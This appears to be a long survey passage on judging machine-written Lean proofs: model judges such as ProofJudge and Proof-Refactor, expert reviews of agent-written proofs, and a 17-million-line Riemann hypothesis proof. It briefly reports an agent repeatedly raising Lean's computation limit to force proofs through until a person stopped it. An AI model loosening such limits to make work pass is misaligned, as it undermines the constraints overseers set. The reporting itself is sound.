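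The main idea of a proof may not be a library lemma. Nikolaou's Lean version of Furstenberg's proof builds its topology from scratch, so it uses nothing directly from Mathlib's topology section. A list of lemmas would also miss the choice of set in the proof of Cantor's theorem.

A fairer test would remove a useful lemma from the library, along with everything that depends on it, and run a prover on theorems that people normally prove with that lemma. The prover might prove only the special case it needs each time, or it might state the general lemma and reuse it. If it produced the general statement that people use, that statement could not have come from the library. The prover might still reproduce the lemma from its training data, so the best candidates would be lemmas added to Mathlib after its training ended.

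## Language models as judges of proof quality: ProofJudge and Proof-Refactor

A human reviewer can notice when a Lean proof repeats a library lemma or hides its main step among routine ones. Counts of tactics or intermediate claims don't reveal these problems, but a language model might notice them, since it can read the proof and search the library. In 2026, several researchers tried using models as judges, and most took the decisions of Mathlib's reviewers as the standard.

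### What Mathlib's reviewers ask for

Contributors propose each change to Mathlib as a pull request, a set of edits that others can discuss before it joins the library. Automatic checks confirm that the code compiles and contains no `sorry`. Anyone may then review the pull request, but only a maintainer can approve it. Contributors must also explain how they used AI and label pull requests that contain a substantial amount of AI-generated code.

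Mathlib's statement of its values lists what reviewers look for. Definitions get the most attention, because Lean can't check whether a definition captures the intended concept. Theorems should assume as little and conclude as much as is reasonable, and reviewers often ask contributors to break them into many small lemmas. Code should be easy to maintain, quick to check, properly named and in the right file. Proofs of 50 lines or more should make the structure of the argument clear, but this is "of less importance than other items". Carneiro was therefore right about Mathlib's priorities, and a judge that agreed perfectly with Mathlib's reviewers would mostly be judging things other than readability.

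Reviewers also ask whether the author is human. Many are unwilling to review a pull request unless a person wrote it, because they are short of time and review is how most contributors learn, not because they assume AI code is worse.

Programs called linters check the simplest conventions. Mathlib's *Style linters* describes one that flags a full stop typed in place of the dot that introduces a new goal. These linters are off by default in other projects because the conventions are, in Mathlib's words, "inherently subjective". Mathlib's *The "flexible" linter* describes a more practical check, which flags tactics such as `rw` when they act on the output of `simp`, because a later change to the library could alter that output.

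Mathlib's *Library Style Guidelines* limit lines to 100 characters and generally call for one tactic per line. They also discourage replacing a final `simp` with the full list of lemmas it used, because a long list hides the important lemmas and breaks whenever someone renames one of them.

Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide* includes examples of changes that reviewers consider improvements. One is from a proof that exp(x log b) tends to 0 as x grows, for b between −1 and 0. (In Mathlib, log b is the logarithm of |b|.) The contributor's version had twelve tactics. It used `have` to state three facts before addressing the limit: that log b = log(−(−b)), that −b is positive, and that log(−b) is negative. The reviewer suggested a version with four tactics. Its first line combines three library lemmas about limits, leaving only the claim that log b is negative. The other tactics prove that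 claim without stating any intermediate facts.

The guide presents the second version as more readable because it makes clear that the proof just combines library lemmas about limits. Yet the change lowers ImProver's declarative score from 3/12 to 0 and doubles the automation rate from 0.25 to 0.5. The guide seems to mean readable to people who know Mathlib. A mathematician who doesn't know the lemmas might well find the first version more readable, as the declarative scores suggest, because it at least states that log(−b) is negative.

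### ProofJudge

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tests whether language models give higher scores to the versions of proofs that these reviewers accept. The judge is a language model that can run up to twenty commands per proof in a copy of Mathlib from before the change. It scores each proof from 1 to 10 on five dimensions: library leverage (how well the proof uses what Mathlib already has), automation fit, structural clarity, statement quality and Mathlib conventions. A program then combines the five scores into a weighted total.

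The test set has 218 pairs, each from a different pull request. Each pair contains the first version of a theorem or other declaration, which reviewers sent back, and the version they accepted. The judge scores each version separately, with no information about the other. Its scores match the reviewers' decision if the accepted version gets the higher score, which would happen half the time by guessing. Caldwell adjusted the scoring instructions on a separate set of 123 pairs, then ran six models three times each on the test set.

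| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | 95% interval | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-5 | 80.8% | 73.6–88.2% | $1.39 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 75.2% | 69.3–81.2% | $0.19 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 70.2% | 63.4–77.3% | $0.14 |
| inkling-small | 69.3% | 60.2–77.8% | $0.13 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 68.7% | 60.6–77.1% | $0.14 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 63.5% | 56.0–71.6% | $0.03 |

All six are better than chance (p < 10⁻⁵ for each). Their exact order is less certain because the intervals are 12 to 18 points wide and overlap a lot.

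Caldwell's worked example, pull request 11640, proves that a closed map (a function that sends closed sets to closed sets) remains closed when restricted to the preimage of a set `s`. The contributor's first version reproved this result, which was already in Mathlib. The accepted version is just `H.restrictPreimage s`, where `H` is the hypothesis that the original map is closed. The judge searched the library, found the existing lemma, quoted its statement and lowered the score for library leverage. All six models marked the first version down in every run.

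Caldwell notes that linters and text searches couldn't have done this, but the review guide recommends the tactic `exact?` for finding duplicates. It searches the library for something that proves the current goal, takes much less compute than a model judge, and might well have found this lemma. A model judge would add more where no such tool exists, such as in judging whether a proof's structure is clear, but Caldwell doesn't report agreement separately for each dimension.

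The selection of pairs probably made the test easier. claude-sonnet-5 went through past pull requests and picked those with significant differences between the two versions, leaving out changes that only satisfied a linter or that involved a new declaration. That seems to exclude a frequent request from reviewers, to move part of a proof into a new lemma. claude-sonnet-5 was also the best of the six judges. It may be the most capable model, but it may also have picked pairs whose differences it was good at detecting.

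### How often the verdicts change

When Caldwell ran a judge again on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts flipped. To see how bad this is, imagine a judge with no settled view of any particular pair, which prefers the accepted version with the same probability p every time. Two runs then disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

This is 31% for p = 0.808 and 46% for p = 0.635, the highest and lowest agreement rates in the table. So a judge that flips nearly half of its verdicts is about as inconsistent as the imaginary one. It favours accepted versions on average, but a single verdict is weak evidence about a single proof. A judge that flips only a fifth of its verdicts must judge many of the pairs consistently.

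The noise also makes it hard to compare two versions of the judge. Caldwell ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see whether it matters. Two runs gave p = 0.34 and p = 0.006, where p here is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the part had no effect. A researcher who did only one run could have reported either no effect or a clear one, depending on the run. Caldwell warns that tests based on one run will produce differences that disappear on repetition. This also applies to using ProofJudge once to compare two provers.

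Averaging many runs would reduce this error, but not a constant bias such as a preference for heavily commented proofs. Caldwell also suggests using a separate judge for each dimension and experimenting with the number of searches.

### A larger test with weaker results

*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found much less agreement. Its dataset contains 15,895 versions of Mathlib pull requests, all of which compiled. Mathlib accepted 11,409 of them, and contributors later revised or abandoned most of the others. Models assessed eight aspects of each version, including naming, documentation, proof readability and overlap with existing results, and then decided whether it was ready for Mathlib.

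For 3,687 accepted versions, the collection also contains an earlier version of the same pull request, as in Caldwell's test. Given all the available information, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored the accepted version higher 51.1% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two models trained to write Lean proofs, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, mostly failed to produce a review. Kimina-Prover's unusable answers were all blocks of Lean code.

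Xie and colleagues also tested two coding agents that could search the library. With the same information, Codex, running GPT-5.4, called 92% of the accepted versions ready but correctly rejected only 12% of the others. This looks far worse than Caldwell's results, partly because Codex called almost everything ready. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a judge's threshold for calling a version ready, was 0.59 to 0.63 for Codex and 0.66 to 0.69 for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (though about half of Claude Code's answers were unusable). These figures are not far from the 68.7% that gpt-5.4-mini scored in Caldwell's test. Caldwell's use of newer models and more clearly different pairs could explain much of the remaining gap, and Xie and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off.

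A judge can reach the same verdict as the reviewers for different reasons. Xie and colleagues compared the models' explanations for 12 correct rejections with the human reviewers' comments. Two explanations identified the reviewers' concern, four partly matched it, and six were unrelated to the documented concerns or unsupported by them. Twelve is a very small sample, but Caldwell's agreement rates could hide the same problem, since they depend only on which version scored higher.

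The reviewers' decisions are an imperfect standard too. Xie and colleagues examined 30 pull requests that Mathlib never accepted and found a documented technical concern in only 20. The others may have failed because the author lost interest or nobody had time to review them. They leave testing Mathlib experts on the same task to later work, so it isn't clear how much better a judge could do.

### Proof-Refactor

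In *Proof-Refactor*, Yiming Fu and colleagues use a model judge to measure whether their program improves machine-written proofs. Programs such as ProofOptimizer make proofs shorter, whereas this one reorganises them around reusable lemmas, which Fu and colleagues call helpers. It works in four phases:

1. **Extraction:** the program turns selected pieces of the proof into separate theorems.
2. **Helper design:** it groups similar pieces and writes cleaner, more general statements to replace them.
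3. **Proving:** it proves the extracted theorems and the helpers.
4. **Repair:** it rewrites the original proof to use the helpers, then deletes the extracted theorems.

Claude Opus 4.6 edits the Lean code and starts a new session for each phase, so only the Lean file carries over. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests which pieces to extract and how to state the helpers.

One example is a 1968 Putnam problem about a sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers. The task is to show that some compact set of rationals isn't contained in any of them. For each n, the machine-written proof picks a rational qₙ that is within 1/(n + 1) of 0 but outside Kₙ. The set consisting of 0 and all the qₙ is compact, and no Kₙ contains it.

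The original proof shows that this set is compact directly from the definition, by constructing a finite cover. Proof-Refactor first states a general lemma that a sequence converges to x if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of x. It then cites Mathlib's theorem that a convergent sequence together with its limit forms a compact set. This shortens the proof from 86 lines to 52 without changing its strategy.

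In the earlier discussion of repeated subproofs, stating the right general lemma was a promising sign that a prover had absorbed human reasoning. Here a system other than the prover that wrote the original proof stated the lemma, and that system had been instructed to produce general lemmas.

### What the rubric rewards

The judge scores 15 properties from 1 to 5, in five groups of three. Signature quality, for example, covers whether the helpers' statements are natural, general and free of unnecessary hypotheses. The judge is instructed not to reward a proof just for being short or having many lemmas, and to penalise unused helpers and broad automation that hides the main idea.

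The test used 96 PutnamBench proofs, which Claude Code wrote using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and AxiomProver's 12 proofs from Putnam 2025. The baseline was Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and a ready-made refactoring command.

| Group | PutnamBench: baseline | PutnamBench: Proof-Refactor | Putnam 2025: baseline | Putnam 2025: Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 3.80 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.31 |
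| Signature quality | 3.46 | 4.14 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Tactic quality | 3.97 | 4.19 | 4.04 | 4.22 |
| Reuse | 3.84 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 4.29 |
| Human readability | 3.67 | 4.18 | 3.99 | 4.26 |

The rise in readability from 3.67 to 4.18 is the difference between two rewritten versions of the same proofs, so it doesn't show how much Proof-Refactor improved the originals. The readability score also averages how clearly a person can read the argument, how close the code is to Mathlib's style, and how easy it would be to maintain. Fu and colleagues don't report these separately, so the gain could come largely from style.

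Brevity alone doesn't explain the scores. On Putnam 2025 the baseline removed 8.3% of the words and Proof-Refactor only 4.5%, yet Proof-Refactor scored higher in every group.

However, the average may not describe a typical proof. In an experiment on a subset of the problems, Proof-Refactor improved the average score by 0.31 points but won on only 39.1% of the problems and lost on 52.2%, so its wins must have been larger on average than its losses. Fu and colleagues describe this as a comparison with the original proofs, but the gains they list for the five groups are identical to the PutnamBench gains over the baseline. It is therefore unclear whether these results compare Proof-Refactor with the original proofs or with the baseline.

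### The check against human review

Fu and colleagues also had people review 28 of the problems using the same rubric. The judge and the human review preferred the same rewritten version for 21 of the 28 (75.0%). With so few problems, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 87%.

Some of this agreement could arise even if the judge couldn't tell which individual proofs were better. Suppose that the judge and the reviewers each preferred Proof-Refactor on 80% of the problems, but independently of each other. They would still agree

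0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the time. Fu and colleagues don't report how often each side preferred Proof-Refactor, so we can't tell how far 75% is above the level of chance. (People also disagree with each other about proofs, which limits how high the figure could go.)

The judge may also have been able to identify the baseline easily. Its instructions call the two versions `benchmark_refactor` and `proof_refactor_pipeline`, and the files may have had the same labels.

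The human reviewers used the same rubric as the model, so their agreement with its scores is evidence that the model applies the rubric roughly as people do. It doesn't show whether people find the higher-scoring proofs easier to read. Testing that would require readers who hadn't seen the rubric. Fu and colleagues also don't report scoring the same proofs twice, so their judge could be as inconsistent as Caldwell's.

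### Preference, authorship and shared taste

Caldwell's pairs show which version reviewers preferred, but not whether a person wrote it. Usually the same contributor would have written both versions. Accepted code can also come from a machine. *MathlibLemma* reports a small trial in which six selected AI-generated lemmas were submitted to Mathlib after their names and proof style were cleaned up by hand. At the time of the report, Mathlib had accepted three and rejected one as redundant. A perfect judge of reviewers' preferences would correctly give those three high scores.

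A model might also agree with reviewers partly because the accepted version is familiar from training. Accepted proofs become part of Mathlib, which is common in training data, while rejected drafts remain only in the records of old pull requests. Giving the model an older copy of the library doesn't solve this, since the model may already have been trained on the later version. Xie and colleagues propose testing on pull requests that close after their collection ends, which would help for any model trained before then.

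If memory doesn't fully explain the agreement, then the agreement is some evidence that language models have learned the preferences of Mathlib's reviewers. But this evidence is only about how models evaluate proofs. A model might recognise a redundant proof when asked to review it and still write one when its only goal is a proof that compiles.

A judge may also have the same preferences as the model that wrote the proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, cite earlier findings that model judges can favour their own output, longer answers, or answers in a particular position. They score proofs written in ordinary language, on 382 competition problems, and ask narrower questions to limit these biases. To score conciseness, they have a model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing its argument, then divide the original word count by the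 new one, so a 600-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were the least concise, with an average score of 3.5.

Petrov and colleagues also measure the amount of computation in a proof separately from how hard its ideas are to follow. For each measure, a judge compares two correct proofs of the same problem, because what counts as a lot of computation depends on the problem. The distinction would be useful in Lean, where a 45-case check can involve a lot of computation and still be easy to understand. Petrov and colleagues don't treat a high score on either measure as better for everyone, since experts and students need different things from a proof. They also value proofs whose ideas transfer to other problems, but none of their measures directly tests whether a reader can apply those ideas elsewhere.

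None of these studies shows how much shared taste affects scores for Lean proofs. A study could test this by having judge models from several companies score proofs by each company's prover, then checking whether each judge rates its own company's proofs higher than the other judges do.

This matters more if developers use judges to train provers or maintain libraries. Caldwell suggests using ProofJudge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. A high score would then no longer be independent evidence of quality. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of formal mathematics that linters and a language model already review. A prover trained on such an archive would learn from code that the model had approved, so it could score well with similar judges even if people found its proofs no easier to read.

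## What experts found when they read machine-written proofs

Fu and colleagues asked their human reviewers to fill in a fixed rubric. An expert who reads a proof without a rubric can report faults that a fixed list would miss, but reading this closely takes so long that the results cover only a few proofs.

### A textbook argument written out by an agent

*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a Lean proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result from graduate-level geometry. A sheaf of abelian groups on a space attaches a group to each open set so that matching local data fit together. Its cohomology groups H⁰, H¹, H², … measure, roughly, how far local solutions to a problem fail to combine into global ones. By the theorem, all cohomology groups above the dimension of the space are zero if the space is Noetherian, meaning that a chain of closed sets in it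 can't keep shrinking forever. For an algebraic curve, which has dimension 1, only H⁰ and H¹ can be nonzero.

Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand. They used only existing Mathlib definitions, so the agent, Claude Code, couldn't make the theorem trivial by redefining something. They also gave it the proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry* to follow.

Hartshorne's proof uses induction on dimension. It first reduces the problem to irreducible spaces, which are not the union of two smaller closed sets. On an irreducible space of dimension zero, sheaves are simple enough that the higher cohomology vanishes. In higher dimensions, the proof applies the induction hypothesis to a smaller closed set, which must have a lower dimension.

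The agent completed a proof of about 5,000 lines in nine working days. One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing it. The overall structure was exactly what the reviewer expected from Hartshorne, but most of the rest was poor.

Definitions were the worst part. The agent had introduced 62, and the reviewer thought it had done only one properly. This was the inclusion of a closed subset in a space, and the agent probably copied the design from Mathlib's version for open subsets. Among the other 61:

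- One gave a name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of X, which is easy to write out. Tan and Testa both noticed this habit in other AI code, and it hinders `simp` as well as `ring`.
- `familyMap f` meant the same as Mathlib's `Sigma.desc f` and saved one character.
- `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor` duplicated Mathlib's `sheafSections`. It has nothing to do with cohomology or filtered colimits, despite its name, which probably came from the place where the agent first needed it.

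Many lemmas were also too narrow to reuse. Some assumed that a short exact sequence came from a particular construction, although the conclusion holds for every short exact sequence. In other places the agent started to prove x = y, but needed only "if x = 0 then y = 0" and proved that instead. Anyone who later needs x = y has to write a new proof. Counts of tactics or claims would not detect this, because a narrow lemma can have the same layout as a general one.

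The proofs themselves had long walls of `have`. They also kept unfolding definitions when they could have cited lemmas about them.

### The second review

Ilin and Nugent turned the review into a checklist. Claude and Codex worked through it for about two weeks, and the same reviewer then read the new version.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Confusing names, no clear organisation | Fixed, with readable documentation |
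| Definitions | Dozens of narrow and often unnecessary ones | No noticeable improvement |
| Theorem statements | Mostly too narrow to reuse | All the requested changes made, but the agent failed to find further ones itself |
| Lemmas for using each definition | Proofs unfolded the definitions instead | Later files cleaner, but the new collection of lemmas bloated |
| Proof style | Walls of `have`, frequent misuse of equality by definition | Better but uneven, with the files on filtered colimits still bad |

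The agents did well on requests with a clear end point, such as removing every use of an old name, but badly when they had to guess what future users would need. For example, the reviewer asked for a set of lemmas about sheaf cohomology, so that later proofs wouldn't have to unfold its definition. The agent made a file for them and added a lemma whenever a proof needed one. The file grew to almost 800 lines, and most of its lemmas suited only the proof that had prompted them. A similar request about dimension, a much simpler concept, went better.

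Proofs that used only Mathlib's definitions were much cleaner than proofs that used definitions the agent wrote. So the style of a proof depends partly on the library it uses, even when the same system writes both kinds of proof.

In the first phase, Lean's limit on computation per step also influenced the agent's style. The agent kept raising the limit, at one point to 64 times the default, and one author told it to make everything work within the default. Removing the higher limits increased the number of gaps in the proof from 3 to 24, and the agent recovered partly by splitting long proofs into named lemmas. A reader would welcome those lemmas, but the agent wrote them to stay within the limit. A modularity score like ImProver 2's can't distinguish lemmas written for that reason from lemmas written to help readers.

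One person wrote both reviews. That person co-authored the study, knew which version was which, and had made the requests on the checklist. Another expert might have approved of five definitions, or of none. Ilin and Nugent have published the reviews and the agents' logs, so someone else could check the judgments. The verdict also depends on the assumption that the code should meet Mathlib's standards. Ilin and Nugent think that code that doesn't meet them could still be useful in a large repository that agents search for facts.

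The argument in this proof is a human one because Ilin and Nugent supplied it, while the style resembles neither Hartshorne's nor Mathlib's. Style and the source of the reasoning can therefore come apart. A comparison of strategies would find a close match with a human proof, and a count of intermediate claims might well place the same file with the AI-generated libraries. Neither would reveal what the model had absorbed in training, because the strategy was in its instructions. (The walls of `have` fit Testa's idea that they come from translating proofs on paper, but Ilin and Nugent don't report a run without the textbook for comparison.)

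### From a Lean file to a paper

AxiomProver had no textbook proof to follow when it worked on the theorems in *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models* (Biswal, Ono and Zhang, 2026). The authors gave it three theorems in ordinary language over two tasks, and for the second task they also gave it the Lean file from the first. AxiomProver translated the statements into Lean and proved them, and nobody repaired the proofs by hand.

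The theorems are about a sequence of polynomials that starts with p₀ = p₁ = 1 and continues with

pᵣ₊₁ = pᵣ − x·pᵣ₋₁,

so that p₂ = 1 − x and p₃ = 1 − 2x. Certain quotients of products of these polynomials encode multiplicities in the representation theory of Lie algebras. According to the first theorem, if someone expands one of these quotients as a power series, either the series stops or all its coefficients are positive from some point on. For example,

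p₂³/p₃ = (1 − x)³/(1 − 2x) = 1 − x + x² + x³ + 2x⁴ + 4x⁵ + …

has one negative coefficient, and after that the coefficients stay positive.

The paper explains this using the smallest root of the denominator, which is x = 1/2 in the example. There the numerator equals (1/2)³ = 1/8, and from x³ onward the coefficient of xⁿ is exactly 2ⁿ/8. In general the coefficients only approximately follow such a simple formula, but the numerator's sign at the smallest root still determines their sign for large enough n. Biswal and colleagues show that the numerator is always positive at that root.

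A mathematician could remember that argument and try it on other quotients. But Biswal and colleagues report that at first glance the Lean proofs look nothing like the paper's account. The Lean files spell out every rewriting step, type conversion, side condition and case split. They also tend to use whichever lemmas and tactics are convenient in the library, even if another route would make the idea clearer. To write the paper's account, the researchers had to understand the script, reconstruct the ideas behind it, and decide which details readers didn't need. They wrote the text of the paper without AI.

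Ono and Zhang work for Axiom Math, which makes AxiomProver, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard its proofs are to read. But they and Biswal describe the difficulty only in general terms and don't show any Lean beside the paragraph that replaced it. The argument about the smallest root could have come from the prover or from the authors as they made sense of the script. Someone would have to go through the Lean files, which are public, to find out. Anyone who judges AxiomProver's reasoning by the published paper is also judging the authors' reasoning.

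### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written only in Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines long, seven times the length of Mathlib, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have written. Only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained a comment, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report on later efforts to shorten the proof.

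A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. Two organisations that support the development of Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement. It gives four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, which experts had examined carefully.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
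- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

People had read the theorem's short statement, but none of this required anyone to read the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, on the situation: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

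### Who made it so long

Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he thought too unreadable to publish. On 23 November he wrote on X that the figure was a joke. He explained that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so "I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the post and gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

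The document that Alpöge made long on purpose seems to have been the prose generated from the Lean code, not the code itself. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that he said the code was full of rubbish but compiled. He also expected others to simplify the argument a great deal. The length of the Lean proof therefore reflects a decision to release it before anyone had tidied it.

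Volunteers first tried to tidy the proof by using automated tools to delete everything that the final theorems didn't depend on. According to Jay, this would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the reduced version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools it needs, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib doesn't yet have.

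On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions. The figures below are Jay's, and the line counts for the two new editions exclude comments and blank lines.

| Version | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | about 175,000 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 792 |

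In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original and that six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had also checked the original.

The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original, although deleting unused code had saved almost nothing. The final theorems, as written, depended on nearly all the original code, but most of it wasn't needed to prove them. If the 6.6% refers to lines, even the final argument was about fifteen times as long as the entire compact edition. A tool that only removes unused code, which is much of what LeanPolish does, would leave most of this excess in place.

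People working with Claude produced all three versions, so one can infer little about Claude's way of reasoning from their length without knowing what those people asked for. Alpöge wanted a proof that compiled. Sernau's team wanted one edition that people could read and another that was as short as possible, and the readable one was four times as long. Sernau's team also started from a finished proof, which Alpöge didn't have, so some of the difference between their versions is that between a revision and a first draft.

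### Must anyone read a proof?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians don't come to believe a theorem just because a proof of it exists. They read the proof, explain it to each other, look for simpler versions and use the result in their own work, and somebody will probably find any serious mistake along the way. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were criticising attempts to prove computer programs correct, because they thought nobody would read or discuss such long, dull proofs, so the proofs would never earn that kind of trust.

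This argument gives little reason to distrust the Riemann proof. The social process that DeMillo and his co-authors described did take place for Mathlib's statement and Lean's checkers, though not for the 17 million lines.

The objection is stronger as an argument about understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By that definition, Alpöge's files weren't yet a proof. The hypothesis is true either way, so the disagreement is about what mathematicians want from a proof besides certainty.

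One reply is that the understanding can come later. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) agrees that understanding is the goal and looks forward to learning more about the proof "as we collectively come to understand it". The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his colleagues should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs. McBurnett quotes him describing the last stage of digestion, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

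The paper on Chebyshev quotients shows that a readable account can follow a Lean proof, at least when the proof is small enough for three people to work through. Work on such an account has started for the Riemann hypothesis. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two more routine estimates. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen further hypotheses, which it states in classical terms but doesn't prove outright. A reader can therefore follow the end of the argument but has to rely on Lean for the hard part.

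Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated map that divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. It also locates the difficulty in proving the bound on primes, after which the remaining steps are fairly well understood. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict the bound, and because the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, there can't be one on the other side either.

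Accounts like these would also help show where the reasoning came from, which is hard to learn from millions of uncommented lines. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's proof of an analogous result over function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. He says he guided the work toward a setting where similar ideas might apply, and that Claude then went far beyond what he could have done. If he is right, the proof builds on a human method, but his guidance may explain that just as well as anything Claude learned in training.

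People need to check the guides against the Lean proofs, because the kernel doesn't check prose. A language model could write a clear and plausible explanation that doesn't match the proof, and no one would notice without comparing the two.

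## Ratings and blind comparisons by mathematicians

Ilin and Nugent's verdict came from one reviewer, who knew that an agent had written the code. Researchers can avoid both limitations by asking many readers and hiding who wrote each proof. The best-known test of this kind dates from 2013 and did not involve Lean.

### A program that wrote proofs in English

The mathematician Timothy Gowers and the computer scientist Mohan Ganesalingam built a program that solves routine problems, mostly about metric spaces (sets in which any two points have a distance), and writes up the solutions in English. They wanted it to take only steps that a person would naturally take. By "routine" they meant problems that an experienced mathematician solves without going back to try something else, so the program never backtracks. It repeatedly makes the first move that applies from an ordered list and stops when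 none does.

Gowers and Ganesalingam chose the order of moves by working through many problems themselves and noting which moves seemed appropriate. Safe moves generally come before risky ones, and tidying up comes first. Unfolding a definition usually comes late, because it can rule out a shorter argument from known theorems. The last resort is to treat an unknown quantity as if it were known and work out its value later.

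One test problem was to show that the intersection of two open sets, A and B, is open. A set is open if, for each point x in it, there is a positive distance δ such that every point within δ of x is also in the set. The program takes a point x in both sets. Because A and B are open, some distance η works for A and some distance θ works for B. The program then treats δ as known, finds that it must be no larger than either η or θ, and picks the smaller of the two, a standard solution stored in its library.

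Turning the program's steps into English was fairly easy. Each move has a matching sentence, and the program leaves out facts that it has only just stated. Gowers and Ganesalingam spent three years working out how the program should solve problems and only ten days on the part that writes. They argued that such crude writing methods worked because the steps were already human-like. They also distinguished odd wording from odd reasoning. Writing a + −b instead of a − b is a wording problem and easy to fix, but rewording won't help if the program reasons about expressions that no person would consider.

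### What the readers noticed

Gowers and Ganesalingam asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to write out proofs for five problems, without telling them why. They posted these and their program's proofs, fifteen in all, on Gowers's blog, in random order for each problem, and invited readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style. Nobody suggested that a program had written any of the proofs, but readers preferred the human ones for most of the problems. One complaint was that the program's proofs included long explanations of how it arrived at choices such as the smaller of η and θ, which mathematicians usually just state.

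In a second post, they revealed that a program had written one of the three proofs of each problem, and asked readers to vote on which one. The final votes were:

| Problem | Votes | Chose the program | Chose the undergraduate | Chose the PhD student | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 50% | 22% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 476 | 57% | 25% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 377 | 43% | 28% | 17% | 13% |
| 4 | 322 | 50% | 25% | 14% | 12% |
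| 5 | 368 | 61% | 18% | 8% | 13% |

Random guessing would pick the program only a third of the time, so the voters could tell the proofs apart to some extent. But many were confidently wrong, including 206 people on the first problem, where 266 were confidently right.

Some voters probably identified the program by a quirk of wording. All its proofs ended with "we are done", and many commenters noticed that exactly one proof of each problem ended that way. Someone who spotted this could identify the program every time without judging its reasoning. The votes also weren't fully independent, because a popular technology forum linked to the post and people discussed it there. It's unclear how many voters were mathematicians.

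The experiment was a success for the program's designers, but it can't show whether a machine has absorbed human reasoning, because Gowers and Ganesalingam coded the human habits by hand and the program learned nothing from human proofs. They also gave it a library of facts suited to each problem. They warned that with a larger library, the program might prove that the sine function is continuous by citing its differentiability, which is correct but absurd as an explanation. A prover that can cite anything in Mathlib could easily do the same.

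### What mathematicians mean by "natural"

Gowers's readers gave points for clarity and style, but mathematicians praise proofs in many other ways. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it on a five-point scale.

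Inglis and Aberdein analysed the ratings with factor analysis, which looks for groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. They found four dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. (They discarded a fifth because it mostly collected words that hardly anyone applied to their proof, such as "careless" and "flimsy".) An adjective's loading on a dimension, from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two go together. These are the loadings of some words that matter for naturalness scores:

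| Adjective | Aesthetics | Intricacy | Utility | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 0.69 | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| simple | −0.12 | −0.58 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| clear | 0.11 | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
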